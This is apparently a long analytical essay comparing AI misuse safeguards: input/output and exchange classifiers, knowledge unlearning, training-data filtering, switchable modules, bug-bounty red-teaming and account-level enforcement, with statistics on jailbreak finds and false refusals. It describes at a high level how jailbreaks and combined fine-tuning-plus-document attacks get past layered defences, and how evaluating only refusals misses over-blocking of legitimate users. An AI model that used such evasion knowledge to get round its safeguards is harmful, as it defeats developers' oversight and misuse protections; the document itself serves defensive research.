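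All of these results assume an "honest but curious" user. Thaker and colleagues defend this assumption for private data by arguing that once somebody has downloaded the old weights, unlearning can't remove the data from that copy. Otherwise, every user goes through the developer's API, where a filter can act. They add that fine-tuning had not proved any harder to bypass than filters. They also suggest using a prompt to hide withdrawn data until the developer can fine-tune the model, which is a small version of the stopgap position.

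### Newer detectors beside RMU

Later systems keep the same basic design, but have better detectors and more elaborate actions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRAGON*, scored each query for hazardous content as follows:

score = [p > τ₁] + highest BERTScore + ROUGE-L

Here p is a trained classifier's probability that the query is harmful, and the bracket equals 1 if p exceeds the threshold τ₁ and 0 otherwise. The other two terms measure how similar the query is in meaning and in wording to stored hazardous prompts. If the total passes a second threshold, the system adds a safety policy and step-by-step reasoning instructions to the query, and the model is supposed to refuse.

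A gate that relies on the model to carry out the refusal depends heavily on the instructions the model receives, and it can fail even when it flags the right query. In a TOFU test with two authors to forget, removing the instructions while keeping the detector worsened a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness from 21.4 to 43.9, where lower is better.

AegisLLM, the system that Cai, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) describe in *AegisLLM*, splits the work between four language-model agents:

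1. An orchestrator reads the query and decides whether it is safe.
2. A responder answers the safe ones.
3. An evaluator checks the query and answer together, and sends unsafe cases back.
4. A deflector refuses or, on a multiple-choice question, picks an option at random.

The table compares both systems with RMU, in percent. The two papers used different models, so results aren't directly comparable across them.

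| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.3 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| | RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| | DRAGON | 25.3 | 26.8 | 58.9 |
| Yi-34B | None | 74.9 | 48.6 | 72.2 |
| | RMU | 30.6 | 27.9 | 70.7 |
| | DRAGON | 31.5 | 28.9 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 70.8 | 47.2 | 63.1 |
| | RMU | 28.3 | 48.3 | 57.5 |
| | AegisLLM | 25.4 | 24.4 | 58.4 |

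The filters now match RMU on hazardous questions and score slightly higher on MMLU, but RMU isn't at its best in every row, and a poorly tuned unlearning method is easier to match. RMU had no effect on Llama-3-8B's cybersecurity score, and in a further test by Wang and colleagues it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's biology score only from 73.1% to 66.8%.

The score of 25.4% also comes about in an odd way. AegisLLM flagged 99.1% of the biology questions, and the deflector then guessed, so the result had to be close to 25% whatever the model knew. Before tuning, the orchestrator had flagged 87.6%. If the deflector guesses on those and the model answers the rest with its usual accuracy of 70.8%, the expected score is

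0.876 × 25% + 0.124 × 70.8% ≈ 31%

Cai and colleagues measured 32%. WMDP accuracy therefore indirectly measures how many WMDP questions the orchestrator recognises, which is useful for assessing a gate but differs from how much a model has forgotten.

The benchmarks may also make the recognition task easier. Cai and colleagues tuned the orchestrator's prompt on 50 questions from WMDP and 50 from MMLU, then tested it on the same benchmarks. The orchestrator could have learned how WMDP questions differ in style from other exam questions, which wouldn't help with a request in somebody's own words. DRAGON's classifier learned from synthetic queries instead, and the full detector flagged 96.7% to 98.9% of WMDP questions, depending on the subject. Zephyr-7B's MMLU score hardly changed, which suggests few false positives on exam questions.

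AegisLLM had more false positives. With Llama-3-8B, tuning raised the share of MMLU questions it flagged from 5.4% to 8.3%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 59.8% to 58.4%. Some MMLU questions concern computer security or virology, but 8.3% is still far more than the 0.1% of ordinary chats that Cunningham and colleagues allowed one of their classifiers to refuse. With Qwen2.5-72B, a stronger model, the tuned system flagged only 1.4% of MMLU questions and still caught 95.2% of those in WMDP.

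Cai and colleagues also tested AegisLLM on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It fully refused 7.9% of the harmless prompts, compared with 7.1% for the unprotected model. Circuit breaking, a method that changes the weights, refused 50.9% of them, although it stopped more of the jailbreaks. Changing the weights can therefore block more legitimate requests than a gate does. The jailbreaks came from a fixed collection, as did DRAGON's robustness tests, which covered misspellings, mixed languages and one known jailbreak. DRAGON's performance did not drop in these tests, but they did not include an attacker who studied the detector and adapted to it.

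### What a flagged query should lead to

Some benchmarks compare a system with a model that never saw the forgotten data. Such a model would usually try to answer, so a refusal can look like a failure. *GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built to suit this standard. A classifier uses the unmodified model's activations to decide whether a prompt concerns forgotten material. If it does, the system finds the most similar stored answer and extracts its key phrases. It then blocks those phrases, and words close to them in meaning, while the model writes.

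In the smallest TOFU test on Llama-2-7B, GUARD's answers overlapped with the forgotten answers by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.41 for a model trained without the data and 0.99 for the original model. An output filter that refused to answer scored zero, and it did far worse than GUARD on the benchmark's statistical test of similarity to the model trained without the data. Judging systems by that similarity therefore favours one that writes fluent wrong answers, which are what the student needs protection from. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, GUARD went too far even by this standard. Its answers to questions about the forgotten articles scored 4.9 out of 100 for overlap in wording with the correct answers, while a model that had never read the articles scored 33.1.

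GUARD also has to store the answers it blocks. A developer who received a deletion request would have to keep the person's data to hide it, and one blocking weapons knowledge would have to keep a file of dangerous answers. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem for private records by storing paraphrased prompts without the answers, but they warn that the store needs tight control. GUARD's main results and list of competing methods don't include WMDP or RMU, so they can't establish how filters compare with removal for hazardous knowledge.

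*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the gate from the effect of the action. The gate compares each query with clusters of forgotten text and, when it finds a match, steers the model's activations away from that subject. The control kept the same gate and threshold but replaced the steering with an instruction to refuse. General usefulness stayed the same. On the smallest TOFU test, overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.50 with steering and 0.80 with the instruction, so the model probably often failed to follow the instruction. A fixed refusal message would have avoided that problem, since the user would never see the model's answer.

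### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance*, studied a more durable form of removal than unlearning. They also asked which further safeguards it needs.

The full filter flags documents by searching for key terms, then uses a text classifier that can restore some of them. A language model extracted the terms from 24,453 scientific documents on hazardous biology that the WMDP project had collected, and the classifier was trained on 198,184 labelled examples. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

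O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models had the same design and each trained on 550 billion tokens, so differences between them should come from the filtering. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains small additions to the weights so that harmless text produces the same activations as before, while harmful text produces activations at right angles to the original ones. A variant also trains the model to withstand deliberate disturbances of its activations.

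Without any attack, the two approaches did about equally well. Circuit breaking suppressed the targeted knowledge slightly more on multiple-choice questions, and filtering suppressed it more when the model had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that harder format, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Neither approach noticeably reduced general knowledge.

The filtered and circuit-broken models differed greatly under retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP documents for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models still resisted this training, which was more than ten times as much as earlier post-training safeguards had withstood. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged.

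These results are the best evidence that removal can last, with some qualifications. The filter's key terms came from the same documents that O'Brien and colleagues later used for retraining, and WMDP questions cover the same topics, so the tests favor the filter. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run more. They expect attackers to struggle mainly with getting good data. The models were weak by commercial standards and had not been trained to follow instructions. An attempt to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the training data failed, and often increased the models' scores on hazardous questions.

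*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also finds filtering more robust than unlearning, but by a smaller margin for the usual method of deleting whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took 1.5 times as many training tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after filtering individual tokens. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. The measures differ, since the paper counts the training needed to match an unfiltered model's predictions on medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to biology questions. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that deleting documents always gives a tenfold advantage.

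### Filtering combined with circuit breaking

A model with no hazardous knowledge of its own can still read hazardous information in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a language model write a question about each one. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The closed-book version gave the tested model only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract.

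The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even when given the abstract, whether or not their training data had been filtered. Adding circuit breaking to filtering also improved resistance to one kind of prompt attack and to direct interference with the activations. The two methods therefore have partly different weaknesses, as defence in depth requires.

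However, none of the models withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage, probably because each attack defeats the layer that would have stopped the other. Retraining undoes circuit breaking, and the passage then supplies what the filter kept out. A developer who tested the two attacks separately would have seen at least one layer survive each time.

Circuit breaking is built into the model's weights, so these results don't test a gate. It doesn't score queries, it has no threshold that a developer can adjust, and anyone who can retrain the model can damage it. A query gate runs outside the model, so a customer who fine-tunes through an API leaves it intact, and the gate can still scan the supplied passage. The combined attack might therefore fail against filtered data and a gate, or it might succeed if the gate misses the passage, and the study can't show which.

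### A gated database instead of a gated model

For models that developers keep on their own machines, O'Brien and colleagues suggest applying the open-book result by connecting the filtered model to a database for trusted users. The system would retrieve documents relevant to their questions and add them to the prompt.

The gate then checks who is asking, which is easier than judging what a question might lead to. A missed query also matters less. If a content classifier misjudges a question to an ordinary model, the model may answer it in full, but an untrusted user of the filtered model gets only what the model can work out or what the user supplies. The developer can also add or delete one document without retraining, a convenience of ordinary databases that Bogen and colleagues found missing in language models.

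The design has drawbacks. The virology student cannot get answers on any of the subject until someone approves her for the database, whereas a gate in front of the model can let her harmless questions through one by one. Filtering has probably removed some harmless virology as well. Even researchers with access may find the system less useful than a model trained on the field. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could find an answer in a short abstract, but a working virologist may need it to connect findings from dozens of papers. Nobody has shown that retrieval makes up for missing training on that kind of task.

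The database design also conflicts with circuit breaking, which stops a model from using hazardous text in its prompt. Trusted users would get no benefit from the database unless the developer served them a separate model without circuit breaking. The design also works only if untrusted users have no other source of documents. If the public model can search the web, the web becomes an ungated database, and the developer needs a classifier on the search results after all. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same searches without the model. This limits the extra harm, but the model still adds some when it explains what it finds.

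*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the knowledge in parts of the model that the developer can switch off. The method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer. During training, text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module and only sometimes updates the shared weights. The developer then runs the model with the module for approved users and without it for everyone else.

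They measure what remains by the compute ratio:

compute ratio = steps the ordinary model needs to reach the same loss ÷ steps in its full training

A ratio of 1 means that the tested model predicts text on a subject as well as a model trained on all the data, and 0.6 means it does as well as that model did 60% of the way through training. In a test on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the extra topics it was meant to keep, and separately trained filtered models averaged 0.96. On one topic that both methods were meant to remove, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. GRAM's results were also close to those of filtering on real text about virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and in models of up to five billion parameters. GRAM produced five versions of a model with the compute of one training run.

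The three designs differ mainly in where the knowledge is and what an error exposes:

| | Gate on the model | Gated database | Switchable modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge is | In the weights | In separate documents | In separate parts of the weights |
| What the gate decides on | Each query | Each user | Each user |
| What an untrusted user gets if a query slips through | Possibly a full answer | An answer from a model without the knowledge | An answer from a model with the module off |
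| What a thief gets from the complete weights | All of the knowledge | Only what the filter missed | All of the knowledge, in the modules |
| What adding a new sensitive subject requires | A new classifier or new training for the old one | New filtering and a new model | New training with another module |

GRAM should suit a researcher better than the database, because its model learned from the sensitive text during training. The evidence that switching off a module removes the knowledge is weaker than the evidence for filtering. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect more retraining to recover some of the knowledge. A query gate could still help with either design, because untrusted users can paste hazardous text into the prompt, and approved users can lose their passwords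 or misuse their access.

### The missing two-by-two experiment

To decide whether to use both removal and a gate, a developer needs to compare four systems built from the same model: no safeguard, removal only, a gate only, and both. The filter studies cover the first three but never put the filter in front of an unlearned model. *Deep Ignorance* covers the first two. No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to test all four systems, with an external gate, against attackers who adapt to each one.

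A few studies come close. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych added an abstention rule to models unlearned with RMU and found that it improved forgetting, but they tested fictitious authors and no determined attackers. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, train knowledge out of a model and then have the system refuse questions about it. The refusal depends on a quantity called free energy, which they calculate from the raw scores z that the model gives to every possible next token:

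E = −T × log Σ exp(z/T)

T is a constant that controls how much the highest scores dominate the sum. Low energy suggests the model is confident in its answer, and high energy suggests it is choosing words almost at random. Training raises the energy on forgotten subjects, and the system refuses when the energy exceeds a threshold. Across three benchmarks, Yang and colleagues report average gains of 25% on Llama models and 33% on Qwen models over earlier methods.

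Refusing when the energy is high helps prevent fabricated answers, since the system refuses where the model has lost the knowledge. But it is a poor second layer against leaks. If the removal training fails on a question, the model still has a confident answer, so the energy stays low and the system doesn't refuse. The two layers therefore tend to fail on the same questions. An external content classifier would avoid this problem because its score doesn't depend on whether the training worked.

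Two other papers identify parts of this gap. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) argues that data cleaning, safety training and runtime filters are each insufficient alone. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, finds that the field still lacks tests of unlearned models against adversaries who know the developer's unlearning procedure and adapt to it. A study of a gate and removal together would need such adversaries to know about the gate as well.

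The analysis of a two-by-two experiment is simple. Suppose attackers attempt the same hazardous tasks against each system. If the gate misses the same share of the modified model's leaks as of the original model's answers, then

success with both = success with removal only × success with the gate only ÷ success with neither

Here is an invented set of results:

| | No gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
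| Original model | 90% | 9% |
| After removal | 30% | 3% expected |

The gate lets through a tenth of what the original model would answer, so the formula predicts a 3% success rate for the combination. If attackers actually succeed 8% of the time, the gate is missing more than a quarter of the leaks, and removal has reduced the success rate only from 9% to 8%. A developer might reasonably decide that so small a reduction doesn't justify the damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary virology, even though removal without a gate cut attackers' success by two-thirds. With 200 tasks, rates of 3% and 8% would mean 6 and 16 successes, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. If the gate let through a tenth as much, the experiment would need about 2,000 tasks to give the same counts.

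Several details would decide whether the results meant anything:

- Attackers should have the same time and budget for each system and should attack it as a whole. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that separate tests of each layer made a stack look safer than it was.
- Some attackers should be able to supply documents or use web search, and some should be able to fine-tune the model through the API, since *Deep Ignorance* shows that these abilities are most dangerous together.
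- The tasks should need written answers. On multiple-choice questions, a gate that guesses at random looks the same as a model that has forgotten.
- Students and researchers should put their own questions to all four systems, and experts should mark the answers. Counting refusals would miss the false answers that unlearned models give.

Testing a leak predictor requires a slightly different experiment. The predictor should flag nearly every hazardous question if it is placed in front of the original model, because that model can answer nearly all of them. The gate-only system would then amount to a ban on the subject. A researcher could instead put a content classifier and a leak predictor in front of the same unlearned model, set both to flag the same share of legitimate questions, and count the leaks each one misses. This would directly test whether a gate works better when it predicts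 which questions the model can still answer.

A small version of the main experiment would be fairly inexpensive because researchers wouldn't have to pretrain any models. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered models together with a matching unfiltered one, and researchers could use the same classifier to screen queries to both. These models would first need some training to follow instructions, and they are too weak to show how much help a real attacker would get. For the strongest commercial models, only the developers could run the experiment, because nobody else has versions with and without removal or can switch off the gate.

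## Red-team tests of classifier gates

Developers have tested gates alone far more heavily than gates combined with knowledge removal. Anthropic and OpenAI have invited outsiders to red-team (attack) their classifiers, and government researchers have attacked them too. Attackers can change their approach whenever the gate blocks them, which makes these tests much harder to pass than the fixed question sets in most filter studies.

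### Building a classifier from written rules

The best-documented gates use constitutional classifiers, which are content classifiers trained on examples that a language model writes from a set of rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built them as follows:

1. Write a "constitution", a plain-language list of subjects to block and subjects to allow. The one for chemical weapons blocks the production of restricted chemicals, for example, and allows school chemistry and the uses of common medicines.
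2. Have a language model with no training in refusal write questions on every subject, and answers to them.
3. Translate and reword the examples, and add attacks of known kinds.
4. Mix in harmless text from contractors, and train a language model to tell harmful examples from harmless ones.
5. Set the thresholds on ordinary traffic.

Finally, they tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within three limits on refusals. Compared with the unguarded model, the gate could refuse at most 0.5% more of the longer chats in WildChat and at most 5% more of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. It could also wrongly refuse at most 5% of WildChat's single questions.

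Sharma and colleagues call the list of allowed subjects essential for limiting wrong refusals, so whether the virology student gets an answer about measles may depend on whether somebody listed basic virology. Written rules also make a gate easier to update than a training-data filter. A developer who learns of a new danger can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

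The output classifier estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer when the estimate passes the threshold. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 answers to attack prompts and found 117 in which the user would have seen harmful information before the system stopped the answer.

### The January 2025 study

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets answers to most questions in a field. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

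The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports included answers to all ten questions. Nine reports included answers to more than six, but no report had more than five fully detailed answers. The most successful participant got only six fully detailed answers across all their reports.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The bounty therefore showed that a very strict gate can withstand a lot of human effort to break it, but did not show whether a usable gate could.

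Sharma and colleagues then built a less intrusive version, which raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of attacks of kinds it hadn't been trained on, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But this version covered only chemical weapons, and it was tested with automated attacks instead of bounty hunters. The 4,720 hours and the 0.38% describe different systems, so they can't both be claimed for one gate. The 0.38% is also imprecise, because it represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. With the improved method and the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

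They also replayed a sample of the bounty's prompts against different combinations of safeguards. Only about 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the classifiers. The rate was 14% against the ordinary safety-trained model. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers clearly reduced success much more than refusal training did, but participants had written these prompts for one particular gate, and attackers would write different ones for a new gate.

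To estimate how far partial answers would help an attacker, Sharma and colleagues imagined a process with many steps that must all succeed. A step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on the most successful participant, they assumed that the gated model gives a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise, so the chance of success per step is

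0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the gate would reduce the attacker's chance of success by a factor of (0.95/0.77)⁵⁰, or about 36,000. The paper's simulation gave a median of about 100,000. Over ten steps, the factor is only about eight. The attack model also assumes that an attacker can't notice a failed step and ask again. Real attackers do this, so I would put little weight on the larger figures.

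### Judging the answer together with the question

Attackers later found that the older pair of classifiers missed answers that looked harmless when read without the question. Cunningham and colleagues responded with the exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together, and then looked for ways to reduce the compute it needed. Their final system is a cascade whose first stage is a linear probe.

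The probe reads the guarded model's activations from every layer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes roughly 1/20,000 of the computation per token that a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need. During training, the probe's scores were averaged over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block.

They also had to deal with labels that cover whole exchanges. A harmful exchange can begin with the same harmless sentences as an innocent one, and a probe trained equally on every token would learn to give those sentences a score of about 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token's contribution to the training loss by

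weight at token t = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at that token and the sum covers the whole exchange. Most of the weight falls on the passages the probe finds most suspicious, so the harmless opening can keep a low score.

In use, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

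Each z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Suppose the probe estimates a 90% chance of harm and the classifier estimates 30%. Their logits are 2.20 and −0.85, and the combined score is 0.83, or about a 70% chance of harm. Whether the system blocks the exchange depends on the threshold.

Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the other classifier's. In the joint-failure calculation, such low overlap between layers reduces the chance that both fail. The evidence comes from about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, and Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights on the same data they used for testing, which slightly inflates the result. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so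 a developer who used it without a second stage would be more likely to block the virology student's harmless questions.

### What the vulnerability counts support

Cunningham and colleagues ran bounties on four systems. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The table adds 95% intervals, calculated by assuming that the finds follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. Costs in the table are relative to the older pair of classifiers.

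| System | Finds and queries | Finds per thousand queries | 95% interval | Cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
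| Probe and classifier cascade | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

All four intervals overlap, and chance could explain the difference between any two systems. If the last system were as weak as the first, its 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 finds on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The counts therefore don't show that the last system is the most robust, even though it has the lowest rate.

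Together, the three newer systems, which all read the answer with the question, had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, less than half the older pair's rate. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. This is modest evidence for exchange classifiers in general. The uncertainty is probably larger than these figures indicate, because participants can build on their earlier finds, which makes the finds less independent.

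Anthropic also altered the bounties between systems by replacing half of the questions, giving later participants sample questions and marking guides, and changing the rewards. The four gates protected three different models. The number of queries is also an awkward measure of effort, since a participant who sends thousands of careless queries makes the gate look stronger.

The evidence on compute is much firmer. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, and the red-team counts give no sign that it is weaker. A gate that needs so little compute is easier to justify for a model that has already lost most of its dangerous knowledge.

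Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 study, but their own version of the older pair refused only 0.073%, and two of the newer systems refused less than the final one. They measured the 0.05% by running the final system on a month of real traffic in a trial deployment. That is one query in 2,000 across all subjects, and the rate could be much higher for people who ask about biology every day.

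No bounty participant found a way to get all eight answers from either cascade. But in a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though this took substantial effort.

### Evasion outside the bounties

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) that an automated attack succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. In other researchers' tests, staged attacks on a layered pipeline of safeguards succeeded 71% of the time.

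Evading a classifier sometimes makes the model less useful to the attacker, but developers can't count on it. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak that left the model almost as capable as before. Without safeguards, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI changed the safeguards.

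Bypasses have become much harder to find in at least one field, biological misuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The later one took about 40 times as much expert time to break on biological misuse, although AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. In a talk that month, AISI's Xander Davies said the time required had risen from ten minutes to seven hours (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). He also reported that a system could take five hours to break on biological misuse but ten minutes on other harmful content. Resistance had little to do with a model's capability, and he credited the gains to engineering work.

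The official results from 2026 mostly concern cybersecurity, so they don't extend that trend directly. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours and couldn't verify how well the final fix worked. For GPT-5.6, released that July, OpenAI ran automated attacks for over 700,000 processor-hours. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected to find more. Its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' labels, which real attackers can't, so a real attack should take longer. Still, the amount of testing a developer does is evidently a poor guide to what an outside expert will find.

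OpenAI's figures also show that the checks in one gate can miss many of the same cases. On a deliberately difficult set of biology cases, its monitor flagged 87.7% of the dangerous prompts, 89.7% of the dangerous answers, and 94.8% overall. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it, the two checks together missed 5.2%, about four times the share expected if their errors were independent. On cybersecurity, they together missed 19.4%, almost as many as the better check missed alone.

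### Flags across an account

A single query often doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. In its published rules for Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic notes that much of what professional security testers do looks the same as an attack, and that the difference is who is doing it and with whose permission. An account's history can provide some of that information.

A user whose queries the gate flags by mistake at the average rate of 0.05% would get 0.5 flags on average in 1,000 queries. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of five or more is about 1 in 5,800. Somebody probing the gate for a weakness would probably get far more, because most failed attempts are flagged. The developer may therefore notice the attack while it is still failing, and can act on the account even if the next query looks harmless.

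The main lesson for defenders from AISI's February result is that improving the classifier alone may not be enough, so AISI recommends also monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. AISI ran its tests on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and it notes that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. The result therefore shows that the classifiers can fail, but not that an ordinary customer could have made them fail unnoticed. *Safeguards in 2025+*, a talk by an AISI researcher, similarly argues that preventing jailbreaks forever is probably too hard, and that making it harder for malicious users to keep their access is more tractable.

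Developers already do some of this. OpenAI sends accounts that pass a set level of risk to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or close the account. Businesses that serve many people through one API account can attach an identifier to each person's traffic, so OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest. OpenAI also trained the later GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk based on their history.

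The calculation above does not hold for specialists. If the gate wrongly flags 2% of a virologist's questions, she can expect 20 flags in 1,000 queries and would almost certainly exceed a limit of five. Her flags also cluster, since one project can produce a week of similar questions. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in fields where legitimate and harmful work overlap, and offers trusted access as the remedy.

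### What bounties cannot show

A bounty with no successful attacks puts a limit on how easy a gate is to break. If successes are independent and occur at a constant rate, zero in n hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 3/n per hour. No participant got all eight answers from the final Anthropic cascade in 1,736 hours, so the true rate for people of similar skill could still be as high as one success every 580 hours. A company with hundreds of millions of users can expect attackers to spend more time than that. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports about 1,000 hours of public bounty work on Claude Fable 5, with no universal jailbreak and two narrower ones, which gives a looser limit on the rate of universal jailbreaks.

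The calculation doesn't cover more skilled people, such as the experts who broke the two-stage cascade, or people with other motives. Someone who could gain more than $35,000, the top reward in the later Anthropic bounties, by using or selling a bypass has little reason to report it. Sharma and colleagues point out that their participants earned the reward for providing half the detail and had no reason to look for anything stronger.

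The number of finds also depends on what counts as one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. One severe find could therefore outweigh a dozen minor ones, but the rates in the table above weight all finds equally once they meet the minimum for counting.

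Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful participants had mainly exploited weaknesses in the automated marking, and that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores implied. One report's apparent success was due to a software error in the gate, which let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer. A bounty on the complete system can catch such errors, which a test of the classifier alone would miss.

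Bounties don't measure how often a gate refuses legitimate users either, since every participant is trying to get a forbidden answer. A gate that refused every query would pass, and the 2025 prototype refused almost half of the queries it received.

Both Anthropic studies scored each answer against what an unguarded model would say, which creates a further problem for a developer who also uses removal. If the developer based the marking guide on a model that had already lost most of the knowledge, half of the guide's detail might be very little, and a harmless answer could count as a successful attack. The results would show how much removal added to the gate only if the developer based the guide on the original model or had experts write it.

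## What deployed gates have cost legitimate users

Bounties leave out the legitimate users whom a gate blocks by mistake. When dangerous queries are rare, these users send nearly all of the flagged queries.

### Rare dangers and frequent flags

Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A gate that flags 0.05% of queries, the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured in their trial deployment, would flag 5,000 a day. At least 4,990 of those would be false positives, even if the gate caught every dangerous query. For half of its flags to be correct, the gate could flag at most 20 queries a day, 250 times fewer. Reviewing one day's 5,000 flags by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 417 hours, or a full working day for about 52 people.

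The flags also don't fall evenly on users. If they all concern a subject that makes up 0.5% of traffic, people who never ask about that subject get no flags, while the gate flags 5,000 of the 50,000 queries about it, or one in ten. If the flags are independent, a specialist who sends 20 such queries a day would have a 12% chance of getting no flags on a given day.

In the earlier example, where the harm was 10,000 times the benefit, blocking was worthwhile if more than about one query in 10,000 was dangerous. In this invented case, one query in 5,000 on the subject is dangerous, so by the same rule the developer could justify blocking the whole subject, although 99.98% of the queries are legitimate. A small group of people who have done nothing wrong would lose access.

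### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made roughly this choice when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It sent most requests about biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, along with requests about cybersecurity and suspected attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers).

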